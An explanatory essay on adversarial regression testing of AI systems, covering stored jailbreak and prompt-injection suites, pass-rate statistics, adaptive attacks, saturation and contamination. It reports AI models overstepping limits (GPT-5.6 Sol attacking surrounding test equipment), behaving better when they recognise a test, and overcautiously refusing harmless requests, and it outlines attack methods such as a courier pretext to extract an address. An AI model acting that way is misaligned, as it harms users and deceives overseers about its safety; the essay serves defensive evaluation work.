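# Outdated Adversarial Test Suites and the False Assurance They Give

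## What an adversarial regression suite is and what a pass shows

Regression testing means re-running a program's old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. If something has stopped working, programmers call the fault a regression. Old bugs can come back in several ways. Someone may merge an out-of-date copy of a file and undo a fix. A fix may cover only the exact case in which a user first met the bug, so similar cases still fail. A team may rewrite a feature and repeat the original mistake. So when programmers find a bug, they usually write a small test that triggers it, fix the bug, check that the test passes, and keep the test. The collection grows over the years, and many teams run it automatically every night or after every change. If a test later fails, either the program has got worse or somebody changed it on purpose and the test is out of date.

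Companies that build AI systems have applied this habit to attacks. Some attacks are jailbreaks, messages that users write to get a model past its training to refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions hidden in a web page or an email that an AI agent will read. Companies also do their own red-teaming, in which people or programs search for ways to make a system fail. An adversarial regression suite is a stored set of attacks, most of which once succeeded, that a company re-runs after each change to check that the system now resists them.

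AI products lose fixes much as ordinary software does. *LLM red teaming* (2026), a guide from Braintrust, which sells software for storing and running such tests, gives the example of the system prompt, the instructions that a product puts before every conversation. An engineer tidying the prompt may delete a sentence without knowing that a colleague added it to stop an attack. Moving to a newer model also changes the product's refusal behaviour all at once, so a prompt that blocked a jailbreak on the old model may not block it on the new one.

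### One finding, followed to the dashboard

In an invented example, an online pharmacy runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up orders. A red-teamer poses as a courier standing outside the wrong building with a parcel of insulin that is getting warm. Over three messages, the red-teamer gives an order number and pleads for help. The assistant looks up the order and replies with the customer's home address.

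To turn this into a test case, the team records four things. The first is the attack, which includes all three messages, word for word, and the order record that the look-up returned, since the same words might fail against a different record. Braintrust advises keeping even the whitespace and the encoding. The team then writes down the expected behaviour, which requires a policy decision because some couriers really are lost. The pharmacy decides that the assistant should withhold the address and offer to pass a message to the customer.

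The scoring rule determines whether a response passes. A few lines of code can fail any response that contains the street name or the postcode. That code would miss "the yellow house across from the station", so the team adds another language model as a grader, with a written rubric and some worked examples. Braintrust recommends comparing such a model's verdicts with human labels before relying on them, since the verdicts can vary from run to run. The last part, the severity label, records how serious a failure would be. The pharmacy marks this one high because a later patch cannot undo the disclosure of a customer's address. Another company might rate it differently. In September 2026 the industry was still working on a common severity scale for jailbreaks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the company's preparations to release its GPT-6 Astra model.

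The engineers fix the assistant, re-run the attack, confirm that it no longer works, and file it as case number 300. From then on, the case counts towards the release gate, a rule that blocks a release unless it meets set test results. At the pharmacy, any failure on a high-severity case blocks the release, while low-severity cases need a pass rate of 95%. Large laboratories use gates too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on capabilities and safety tests published with the model, describes "blocking alignment evaluations" that Astra had to pass before wider use inside OpenAI.

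On release day a manager opens a dashboard and reads "Adversarial regression: 300/300". The score doesn't show the courier, the address or the argument over what to do about real couriers. Braintrust notes that two versions can have the same pass rate and fail on different attacks, so a manager who reads 299/300 can't tell whether the failed case involved a rude joke or a home address.

### Returned failures and present risk

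The manager might want to know from that line whether any failure the company knew about has come back, and whether the assistant is safe against the people who will attack it this month.

Engineers build a regression suite to detect old failures that have returned, as some do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tests OpenAI's models before release. One of its benchmarks asks an AI agent for help in evading the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers (programs that watch a conversation and block dangerous answers) switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused only 2.1% of the requests under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated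 variant that refused all of them. Every configuration with the production safeguards on had refused throughout, so only one of several layers of protection had failed. The failure still mattered, because a jailbreak can get past the classifiers and OpenAI can disable them for trusted customers. Although SecureBio's benchmark is a set of dangerous requests and not a collection of past jailbreaks, re-running it served the same purpose as a regression suite by showing that the model's own refusals had nearly disappeared between two versions.

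It was probably not an isolated case. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports from OpenAI's own card for that release that the company adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". If a company stopped checking whether old failures had returned, it would release models with some of those failures.

Assessing present risk takes evidence beyond a regression pass. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports separately on regression tests of known jailbreaks, systematic variations on established attacks, and automated searches for new methods. The regression tests found "no material regressions". Neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But the searches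 for new methods did find further jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI put mitigations in place.

None of this shows that Astra was unsafe at release. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot do. In one measured portion of the effort, just running the model under attack took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. Four private red-teaming organisations, working separately, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But there were new jailbreaks, and a reader who had only the regression result would have had no reason to expect them. Two days before the launch, OpenAI had described its new wave of red-teaming as "in addition to" regression testing.

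Regression testing builds on the search for new attacks. In its card for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, mitigates them and retests. Each attack the search finds becomes a test in the next regression run, so the suite grows but always trails the search.

### What 300 clean passes establish

It is tempting to read zero failures as a failure rate of zero. A short calculation gives the correct reading, at least under ideal conditions. Suppose that attacks of a certain kind succeed with probability $p$, and that testers draw $n$ of them independently and at random. The chance that the system resists all $n$ is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set that chance to 5%:

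$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small $p$ the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. For the pharmacy's 300 cases, the exact bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were 1% or higher, all 300 cases would pass less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.

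Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The 1% bound assumes that the cases are independent, but stored attacks come in groups of similar variants. Suppose the pharmacy's 300 cases are rewordings of 20 basic tricks, and all versions of a trick tend to work or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always do, the suite holds only 20 independent observations and the bound rises to about 14%.

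Representativeness is the harder problem. The bound applies only to the pool of attacks the testers sampled, and the courier case was not sampled from a pool. It was added to the suite because it worked against an older version of the assistant, and the engineers then used it to guide their repair. Cases chosen this way are unusually hard for the old version. OpenAI makes this point about its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which attacker models generated with instructions to break past GPT models. It says the lower refusal rates of those older models are "expected" and do not represent ordinary traffic. The same cases are probably too easy for the repaired version, since the repair targeted them. Neither version's score estimates how often the next new attack will work.

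OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts in each of these evaluations from a held-out attacker that had supplied no training data for Astra. This is an improvement because a good score on those prompts cannot come from training on the same attacker's output. However, the prompts are still fixed in advance, and OpenAI still chose the attacker.

Even a perfectly random sample of messages would miss part of the risk, because attackers search for messages that work. A success rate of one in a thousand across all plausible messages doesn't rule out one message that works nearly every time, and a person who finds that message will keep using it. For the same reason, a test with a fixed list of messages provides little evidence about adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to a particular system.

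OpenAI tested whether Astra would break into surrounding test equipment when its assigned hacking task proved too hard. Astra never tried, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had mounted substantial attacks in 55.4% of cases. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, since the test covers only two planted services in unusually difficult challenges. Similarly, resisting every stored jailbreak in a regression suite does not establish that a model would resist other attacks.

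### The same attack, run twice

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the courier's three messages may get a refusal on one run and an address on the next. Each test case therefore has its own failure rate, rather than the fixed pass or fail assumed so far, and a single run samples that rate only once.

Putting $n = 1$ into the exact formula gives $p = 1 - 0.05$, or 95%. One pass on one case is therefore very weak evidence, since it rules out only failure rates above 95% at the usual confidence level. If the courier trick works one time in ten, a single run will pass 90% of the time, and ten runs will all pass about 35% of the time. The team would need 29 clean runs to bring the 95% upper bound on that case's failure rate below 10%.

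Random variation can also make a useless fix look effective, because cases enter a suite after an attack has succeeded. Suppose an attack works only one time in five, and the red-teamer happened to succeed on the first try. If the engineers then add a fix that does nothing, a single re-test still has a four in five chance of passing, and if it passes, the case goes into the suite as repaired. With enough cases like this, a suite can show a large improvement even though the fixes did nothing. Running each attack many times before and after the fix guards against this.

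A strict gate can also block too many releases. If each of 300 cases has a 1% chance of failing on any given run, about 95% of runs will contain at least one failure, and the gate will block nearly every release. A team that re-runs the suite until every case passes has in effect disabled the gate.

Some of Astra's published results account for repeated attempts. In the evaluation with adaptive, multi-turn attackers, OpenAI counts a success only if the model avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. For prompt injection, Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. The 15-attempt figure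 is the more relevant one to report when attackers can try again, as they usually can.

All of these limits apply from the day a team finishes its suite. The suite can then become outdated in three ways. Attackers drop methods that have stopped working and find others. The system changes through new models, new tools and training that may include the stored attacks themselves. These changes sometimes lead to saturation, where scores are so near the maximum that the test no longer separates better systems from worse ones. The company's rules also change, so a response it once wanted may now count as a failure, or the reverse.

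## How attackers move away from fixed tests

An old set of attacks lacks whatever attackers have invented since its owners last updated it. A fixed set contains only inputs somebody wrote in advance, so it can't reproduce an attacker who reads the system's reply and adapts the next message. These two faults need different repairs, though people often treat them as one. The pharmacy could bring its set up to date in a week by having its red-teamers write 300 new attacks, but the set would still be fixed. If the assistant refused an attack, the test would move on to the next case. A person posing as a courier would read the refusal, notice that the assistant had offered to pass on a message, and build the next story around that offer.

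Adaptive tests can also go out of date. A program that rewrites its attacks after each refusal relies largely on the techniques its developers gave it when they built it. This is presumably why OpenAI used its latest internal attacker models for new rounds of automated red-teaming on Astra.

### Network traffic from the 1990s

In an older case from network security, tests became misleading mainly because they were old. An intrusion-detection system watches network traffic and raises an alarm when some of it looks like an attack. Researchers compare these systems by running them on recorded traffic with the attacks labelled. The recordings take a lot of work to make, so people reuse them. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, recall that datasets from the 1990s became obsolete within two years of release but stayed in wide use for more than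 a decade. So for at least eight years, a detector could score well on traffic that no longer resembled real network traffic.

Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the same of today's benchmarks for AI agents' hacking skills, such as CyberGym, which contains 1,507 software vulnerabilities. They would prefer benchmarks that are updated the way a consumer price index is.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

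*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on fixed tests for language models. The researchers attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, tuning their methods to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

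The attacks came from four families. Gradient methods use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes to a prompt would help the attack. In reinforcement learning, the attacker is a language model trained with rewards for attacks that come closer to working. Search methods generate many variants, keep the best and vary those again. The last family consisted of attacks written by people in an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work.

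| Type of defence | Names | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two; 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tried; 96% |
| A separate model that flags attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
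| A hidden check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tried; 95% |

For some defences, the researchers compared fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Two of these defences were Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, compared with 96% for adaptive attacks.

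The AgentDojo attacks were both old and fixed, but the fact that they were fixed seems to matter more, because Nasr and colleagues did not need a fundamentally new kind of attack. They patiently applied existing ideas to one defence at a time. A new list of fixed prompts would probably have missed the same weaknesses. The results for MELON support the same conclusion. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. A search attack that knew nothing about the defence, but could see whether each try had worked, succeeded 76% of the time. Giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence raised that to 95%.

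The human contestants did better still. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, and the contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants' result partly reflects the number of attempts, since a few hundred people make many between them.

These attackers had advantages that real attackers may lack. After each try against a detector, the search program received the detector's confidence score. The researchers also allowed themselves a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. They kept each original paper's way of testing, so the figures aren't a fair ranking of the 12 defences. The study doesn't predict how many real attackers would get past a given product, but it does show that the near-zero figures couldn't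 predict this either.

Carlini had given the same warning six years earlier about image classifiers, which people can fool with tiny changes to a picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient, and describes evaluation against them as "of very limited utility".

The pattern still held in September 2026. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same guards on the same model against both fixed and adaptive attacks. One guard was Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that screens conversations for harmful content. It cut the success rate of a fixed set of adversarial prompts against the model DeepSeek V4 Flash from 25.6% to 8.2%. A buyer who saw only those figures would conclude that it stops about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But it reduced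 the success rate of one adaptive attack program only from 98.0% to 97.9%, and that of another from 50.0% to 39.9%.

In the same experiments, the program that beat the unguarded DeepSeek model 98% of the time beat an unguarded Kimi K3 only 19% of the time, so adaptive attackers are not equally effective against every model. The researchers' defence, which generates a new rule after each successful attack, limited the two programs' success rates on the DeepSeek model to 17.8% and 7.8%.

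### New attacks that fail on the first try

In the studies so far, the fixed attacks were also older than the adaptive ones, so the results only partly separate the effect of being fixed from the effect of being old. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates them more cleanly. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios. In each, a defending model is given a job and an attacking model controls one piece of the input. In one scenario, the defender weighs the reviews of a conference paper, and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. A program then checks whether the defender accepted a paper it should have rejected.

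The attacker has up to 15 rounds. After each failure, it receives the defender's answer and the checker's feedback, then writes a new attempt. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, as when a person opens a new chat. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pairing, for a total of 945. The table shows the share of battles in which the attacker had succeeded by a given round.

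| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. Both versions show the same pattern, with success still rising when the battles stopped.

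A current model wrote all 945 first-round attacks on the spot, so none were old, but only 3 worked. A tester who stopped there would have had a new test set and a nearly perfect score, and would have missed 105 battles that the defender went on to lose.

The advantage of 15 attempts over one seems to depend on what the attacker learns along the way, not just on the number of tries. In three scenarios, the researchers gave some attackers the usual 15 attempts but hid the earlier attempts and replies from them. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The samples are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck.

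The researchers then turned successful attacks into fixed tests, as a company does when it adds a finding to its regression suite. They saved the full sequence of messages from 62 successful battles and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. The replays worked in 67% of trials against the model that the attack had originally beaten, and in 12% of trials against the other two.

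A model that had not been repaired would still "pass" about a third of the time on attacks that had already beaten it. A company that switched models could see a pass rate near 88% on its stored attacks, even if the new model were no safer than the old one. Attacks saved from battles with Gemini worked against Opus in only 3 of 114 trials. But when live attackers tried to get a previous user's password, they beat Opus in 9 of 15 battles and Gemini in only one. A suite built from Gemini's failures would have done very little to test for this weakness in Opus.

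Tests with adaptive attackers can also give evidence that a defense works. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. In the conference-paper scenario, attackers won 13 of 45 battles before the change and none after it. In the password scenario, they won 18 of 45 both before and after. Because the attackers could adjust to the new paragraph as they went, their failure in the conference-paper scenario is better evidence for the fix than a failed replay of the old attacks would be. However, that result covers only one attacking model with 15 rounds. Pooling the results of all three attacking models yielded about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker had found, though it took three times as many battles.

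### How risk grows with the number of attempts

OpenAI reports defender success on multi-turn jailbreak tests as a function of $n$, the number of attempts the attacker gets. Astra had to resist all $n$ attempts to succeed. It did better than earlier models on this measure, against attackers that differed from those used in its training.

Even small risks per attempt add up quickly. If attempts are independent, the defender's chance of resisting all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$, as calculated earlier, and it falls to one half after roughly $0.69/p$ attempts. In OpenAI's internal tests of prompt injection hidden in outside content, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The table shows what those two rates would imply over repeated independent attempts.

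| Attempts | Resists all, at 96.23% each | Resists all, at 99.79% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 81% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | 12% |

The two systems differ by less than four percentage points on a dashboard, but an attacker who wants an even chance of success needs about 18 attempts against one and about 330 against the other. The improvement is much larger than it looks, though a determined attacker could still get through.

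Real attempts are not independent, though, and the formula can err in either direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in Gray Swan's tests, a single strong attack got through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, ten attempts in 33.6% and a hundred in 63%. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. A likely reason is that some targets are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten, and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5% for a single attempt, but it rises only to about 10% after ten attempts and stays there even after a thousand.

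Learning tends to raise attackers' success rate above what independent tries would give. In the 945 battles, about 0.3% of first-round attacks succeeded. Fifteen independent tries at that rate would give just under 5%, but the attackers reached 11.4%. The starting rate is uncertain because it rests on only three successes, but the results from attackers who couldn't see their history also suggest that learning explains the difference. A company therefore can't calculate its risk after a hundred attempts from a score for one attempt, and someone has to run all hundred to measure it.

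The success rate over repeated attempts also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

Some newer results are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% by the rule of three ($3/n$). On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic has still clearly made prompt injection harder,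 and a company that kept using the outdated Opus 4.5 figures would now be too pessimistic.

### Stronger tools for attackers in 2026

The models attackers might use also improved during 2026. OpenAI rates Astra, released in September, as its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against misuse in response, so attackers can't count on using all of that ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success on the easy tier of a test using real software and hardware rose from 14% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 63% for Astra.

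These tests measure how well models attack computers, which is a different skill from persuading a pharmacy's AI assistant to reveal an address. They matter here because a model that can work through such tasks unaided could also make patient, repeated attempts on an AI product. This could make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without producing new kinds. In that case, adding new tricks to a suite will address only part of the change, because attackers will also try the old ones more times. A team that decided in the spring that ten attempts per case was a realistic budget should probably revisit that number.

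### When the worst case matters

A product manager could object that adaptive tests measure a danger that hardly any user will produce. Customers of an online pharmacy ask about deliveries. Very few will send 15 carefully revised messages, and fewer still will train a model to do it for them. On this view, a company that guards against such attacks will end up refusing reasonable requests.

The objection is right about some decisions. The pharmacy needs to look at the usual case if it wants to know how many complaints to expect next month, how many staff it needs to review flagged conversations, or whether a new filter annoys too many honest customers. A defence that fails against experts can also be worth having. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tried, but they still call detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

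But a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how the model handles ordinary customers either, because they didn't write it. To measure that, the company needs a sample of real conversations, including long ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on suicide and self-harm without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 99.3% of risky single messages but responded appropriately in only 60% of multi-turn conversations.

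Decisions should be based on the worst case when one successful attack does most of the harm, or when others can easily copy one person's success. Such decisions include whether to release a model that can write working exploits, whether to let an agent read strangers' emails and make payments in the same session, and whether to remove a second safeguard because the first looks strong. In these cases it hardly matters that 99.99% of users are harmless, because the attacker chooses when to attack and which message to send, and can post the message online afterwards.

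Carlini and colleagues put the difference formally. Let $L$ be the harm that results from an input. The usual case is the average of $L(x)$ over the inputs $x$ that people normally send. The worst case is the average of

$$\max_{x'} L(x')$$

where $x'$ ranges over every version of $x$ that the attacker is able to produce. A few hundred random samples will estimate the usual case well, but random sampling is close to useless for finding the maximum. If a system fails on one input in a billion, Carlini and colleagues point out, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure.

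Testing against "every version the attacker is able to produce" needs a limit, or no system would ever pass. Security researchers call that limit a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It also keeps worst-case testing affordable for a small company. The pharmacy's most worrying attacker may be someone looking for a former partner's address, who can see the assistant's replies but not its instructions, and who will keep trying for an evening. The assistant doesn't need to withstand 200,000 GPU-hours of searching. The pharmacy could have a person or a program that sees the replies make 50 attempts, and record how often the assistant reveals the address.

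## When the system has learned the tests

A suite can also lose its value because of changes the company makes to the system. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passed 240 of its 300 stored attacks last year and passes all 300 today. Engineers changed the assistant many times in between, and they could see the suite's results as they worked. The suite is now saturated, meaning the score can't go any higher, so it can't show whether next month's version is better than this one.

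A regression suite is supposed to reach 100% and stay there. But a company can get there in four ways, which leave the assistant with very different defences against attacks that aren't in the suite.

### Four routes to a perfect score

The assistant may really have improved. Perhaps the company moved to a model that treats a customer's address as private no matter who asks, so it refuses couriers, former partners and debt collectors.

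Or the engineers may have repaired exactly the failures that the suite found. Boris Beizer, a software engineer, called this the pesticide paradox in his 1990 book *Software Testing Techniques*. Just as a farmer who sprays the same pesticide every year is left with the insects it doesn't kill, programmers who fix every bug their tests find are left with the bugs those tests can't find. Suppose an assistant began with 100 weaknesses, of which the suite could detect 30. After a year of careful repairs, the suite detects none, but 70 remain, and attackers will search for them. The repairs were worth making, but from then on the assistant would get the same perfect score whether it had 70 weaknesses left, or 7, or none.

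Engineers often repair a language model by training it further, which opens a third route. If they put the courier conversation into the training data, the model can learn to refuse that conversation without learning the general rule. Researchers call this contamination. Training on close variants of a test case causes much the same problem. A program might write 1,000 versions of the courier trick, and the team might train on 900 and test on the other 100. No test case appears in the training data, but a good score mainly shows that the model has learned the courier trick.

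Finally, the model may recognise that it is in a test and behave better than it otherwise would. If the stored order belongs to "Test Customer, 1 Example Street", a capable model has a strong hint.

A single score can't separate these explanations, but the gaps between several scores can.

| What the team runs | What a lower score would suggest |
|---|---|
| New cases from the source that supplied the stored ones | Engineers patched the exact cases, or trained on them |
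| New cases from an attacker that played no part in training or repair | The system has adapted to one style of attack |
| The stored attacks with signs of a test removed | The model recognises tests |

If none of the scores falls, real improvement becomes the best explanation, at least for the kinds of attack in the new sets.

A new set of attacks may be harder than the old one, so the team also needs a reference model that neither set was built to beat. Suppose the current assistant scores 100% on the stored attacks and 85% on new ones, while the reference model scores 70% and 68%. The new set is about 2 points harder, so roughly 13 points of the assistant's 15-point drop probably come from fitting it to its tests. The assistant's own older version would make a poor reference, because the stored attacks were chosen because they beat it. The team also can't tell from the scores whether the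 engineers wrote a patch by hand or trained the assistant on the same cases, so someone has to look up what they did.

### OpenAI's changes of test, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's system cards long reported results on a standard set of requests for content that its policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) described this set as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to replace it in its system cards with Production Benchmarks, a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, most with several rounds of messages.

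The same month, OpenAI released two models whose weights anyone can download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives both models' results on both sets. Each score is the share of responses that a grading model classified as not unsafe, with the standard set listed first and Production Benchmarks second.

| Kind of request | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 100% → 81.7% | 100% → 84.5% | 100% → 63.3% |
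| Non-violent wrongdoing | 100% → 69.2% | 99.1% → 65.8% | 98.3% → 57.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 100% → 96.7% | 99.0% → 86.2% | 100% → 93.9% |

On violent wrongdoing, o4-mini and GPT-4o both scored 100% on the standard set, but their scores were 21 points apart on the new set. All four models that OpenAI compared scored 99.6% on the standard set's combined hate category. On harassment and threats, one part of that category, their Production Benchmarks scores ranged from 69.5% to 83.2%.

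OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models were handling badly, as it explained in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026). GPT-4o's score therefore doesn't mean that it gave unsafe answers to a third of users who asked about violence. To estimate ordinary behaviour, OpenAI took recent user conversations with an earlier model, had GPT-5.4 write the last reply, and extrapolated that about 99.95% of GPT-5.4's outputs would comply with the harassment policy. The choice of conversations can move a score on much the same behaviour from about 70% to nearly 100%.

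Production Benchmarks made the models distinguishable again, but the pesticide paradox recurs with any test set built from known failures. When GPT-5's faster model did worse than GPT-4o on hateful threats, OpenAI promised improvements aimed at that category. That was the right response, but later scores in the category partly measure how well OpenAI fixed the failures this set found.

The jailbreak test had a similar problem. It inserted known jailbreaks into requests from the standard set, and GPT-5's reasoning model resisted 99.5% to 99.9% of them, depending on the category. Before the same release, 19 red-teamers with doctoral-level training in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the model and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. Three of these produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing biological weapons, though a separate monitor would have blocked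 that information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found several more ways past the model's refusals, including one that got past every layer of protection. The jailbreak test covered other subjects, such as violence and hate, so its high scores did not reveal these weaknesses. By GPT-5.4, OpenAI had replaced the test with multi-turn attackers that adapt to the model's replies.

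OpenAI disclosed that both of its prompt injection evaluations for GPT-5.4 were "splits of the data we used for training" and so did not show how well the model would handle new attacks. The phrase leaves it unclear whether the model had trained on the test cases themselves or only on similar ones. Such tests can still show whether the training worked and whether a later model has lost what an earlier one learned. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on one of the two. By September, OpenAI had dropped what appear to be the same two tests because recent models had saturated them.

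Astra's fixed jailbreak sets directly addressed the overlap problem by drawing half their prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data. This held-out half is more informative if its attacker differs substantially from the one used in training. Two attacking programs built on similar models with similar instructions will probably find many of the same tricks. The halves also need separate scores. A model that refused every prompt from the familiar attacker and 90% of those from the other would score a respectable 95% overall, but the ten-point gap between the halves would matter more.

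Training and testing still overlap for prompt injection. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red evaluations for its internal prompt injection results. On these, the failure rate for instructions hidden in outside content fell by a factor of 18 with Astra. Gray Swan's outside test showed a smaller gain over GPT-5.6 Sol, a factor of three or four per attempt if the attempts were independent. The two tests use different attacks and scenarios, so the difference between their results doesn't cleanly measure how much Astra adapted to GPT-Red, but it does suggest using the outside figure to estimate how the model will do against attackers it hasn't trained against. On another GPT-Red evaluation, in which users try to override higher-priority instructions, Astra has already reached 99.99%, so that test is saturated too.

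### Anthropic's harder requests

Replacing a saturated test doesn't always lower the score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes single-message tests that had also become saturated. The existing set had about 6,000 handwritten prompts, some harmful and some harmless but on sensitive subjects. Anthropic generated 140,000 new ones, half of each kind, and reworded them in various ways to make them harder. It made the intent of harmful requests less explicit. For example, it removed the mention of sex work from a request about recruiting vulnerable teenagers for it, and used the phrase "employment arrangements" instead. It added academic framing or long justifications to the harmless requests.

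The new prompts were all in English, so the fairest comparison is with the English results on the old set. Each entry lists the old set's result first, then the harder set's.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 99.11% → 99.18% | 0.37% → 0.04% |
| Opus 4.5 | 99.48% → 99.28% | 0.22% → 0.83% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% → 98.40% | 0.04% → 8.50% |
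| Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% → 98.62% | 0.04% → 6.01% |

Scores on harmful requests hardly changed when Anthropic tested the models on tens of thousands of new prompts designed to be less obvious. This is some evidence of real improvement, but the new prompts may not have been much harder. Anthropic generated them from scratch rather than rewording the handwritten ones, so the underlying requests may have been easier. Scoring each request before and after rewording it would settle this. The prompts were also single messages, not adapted to the model's replies. Jain and colleagues' attackers, who could revise their attempts, sometimes beat the same Opus 4.6.

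The new set of harmless requests reversed the ranking. On the old set, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 looked like the least overcautious of the four models and Opus 4.6 like the most. On the new set, Sonnet 4.5 refused one request in twelve and Opus 4.6 almost none. Part of Opus 4.6's improvement arose because the new set left out questions about powerful explosives, which that model treats with more caution. The difference between the models came from how they treated long explanations. When a supposed medical student described a hospital rotation at length and then asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, Sonnet 4.5 took the detail as a sign of a false pretext and declined, while Opus 4.6 answered.

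This habit would probably have raised Sonnet 4.5's score on a suite of old jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks also open with a long story about why the user needs the information. An assistant that distrusts every user can get a perfect score on adversarial tests.

Tests that can no longer rank finished models can still reveal clear regressions, so Anthropic kept its old ones. For example, early in Opus 4.6's training, Anthropic's staff noticed too many refusals of harmless prompts, traced them to prompts containing images, and reduced the refusals with further training.

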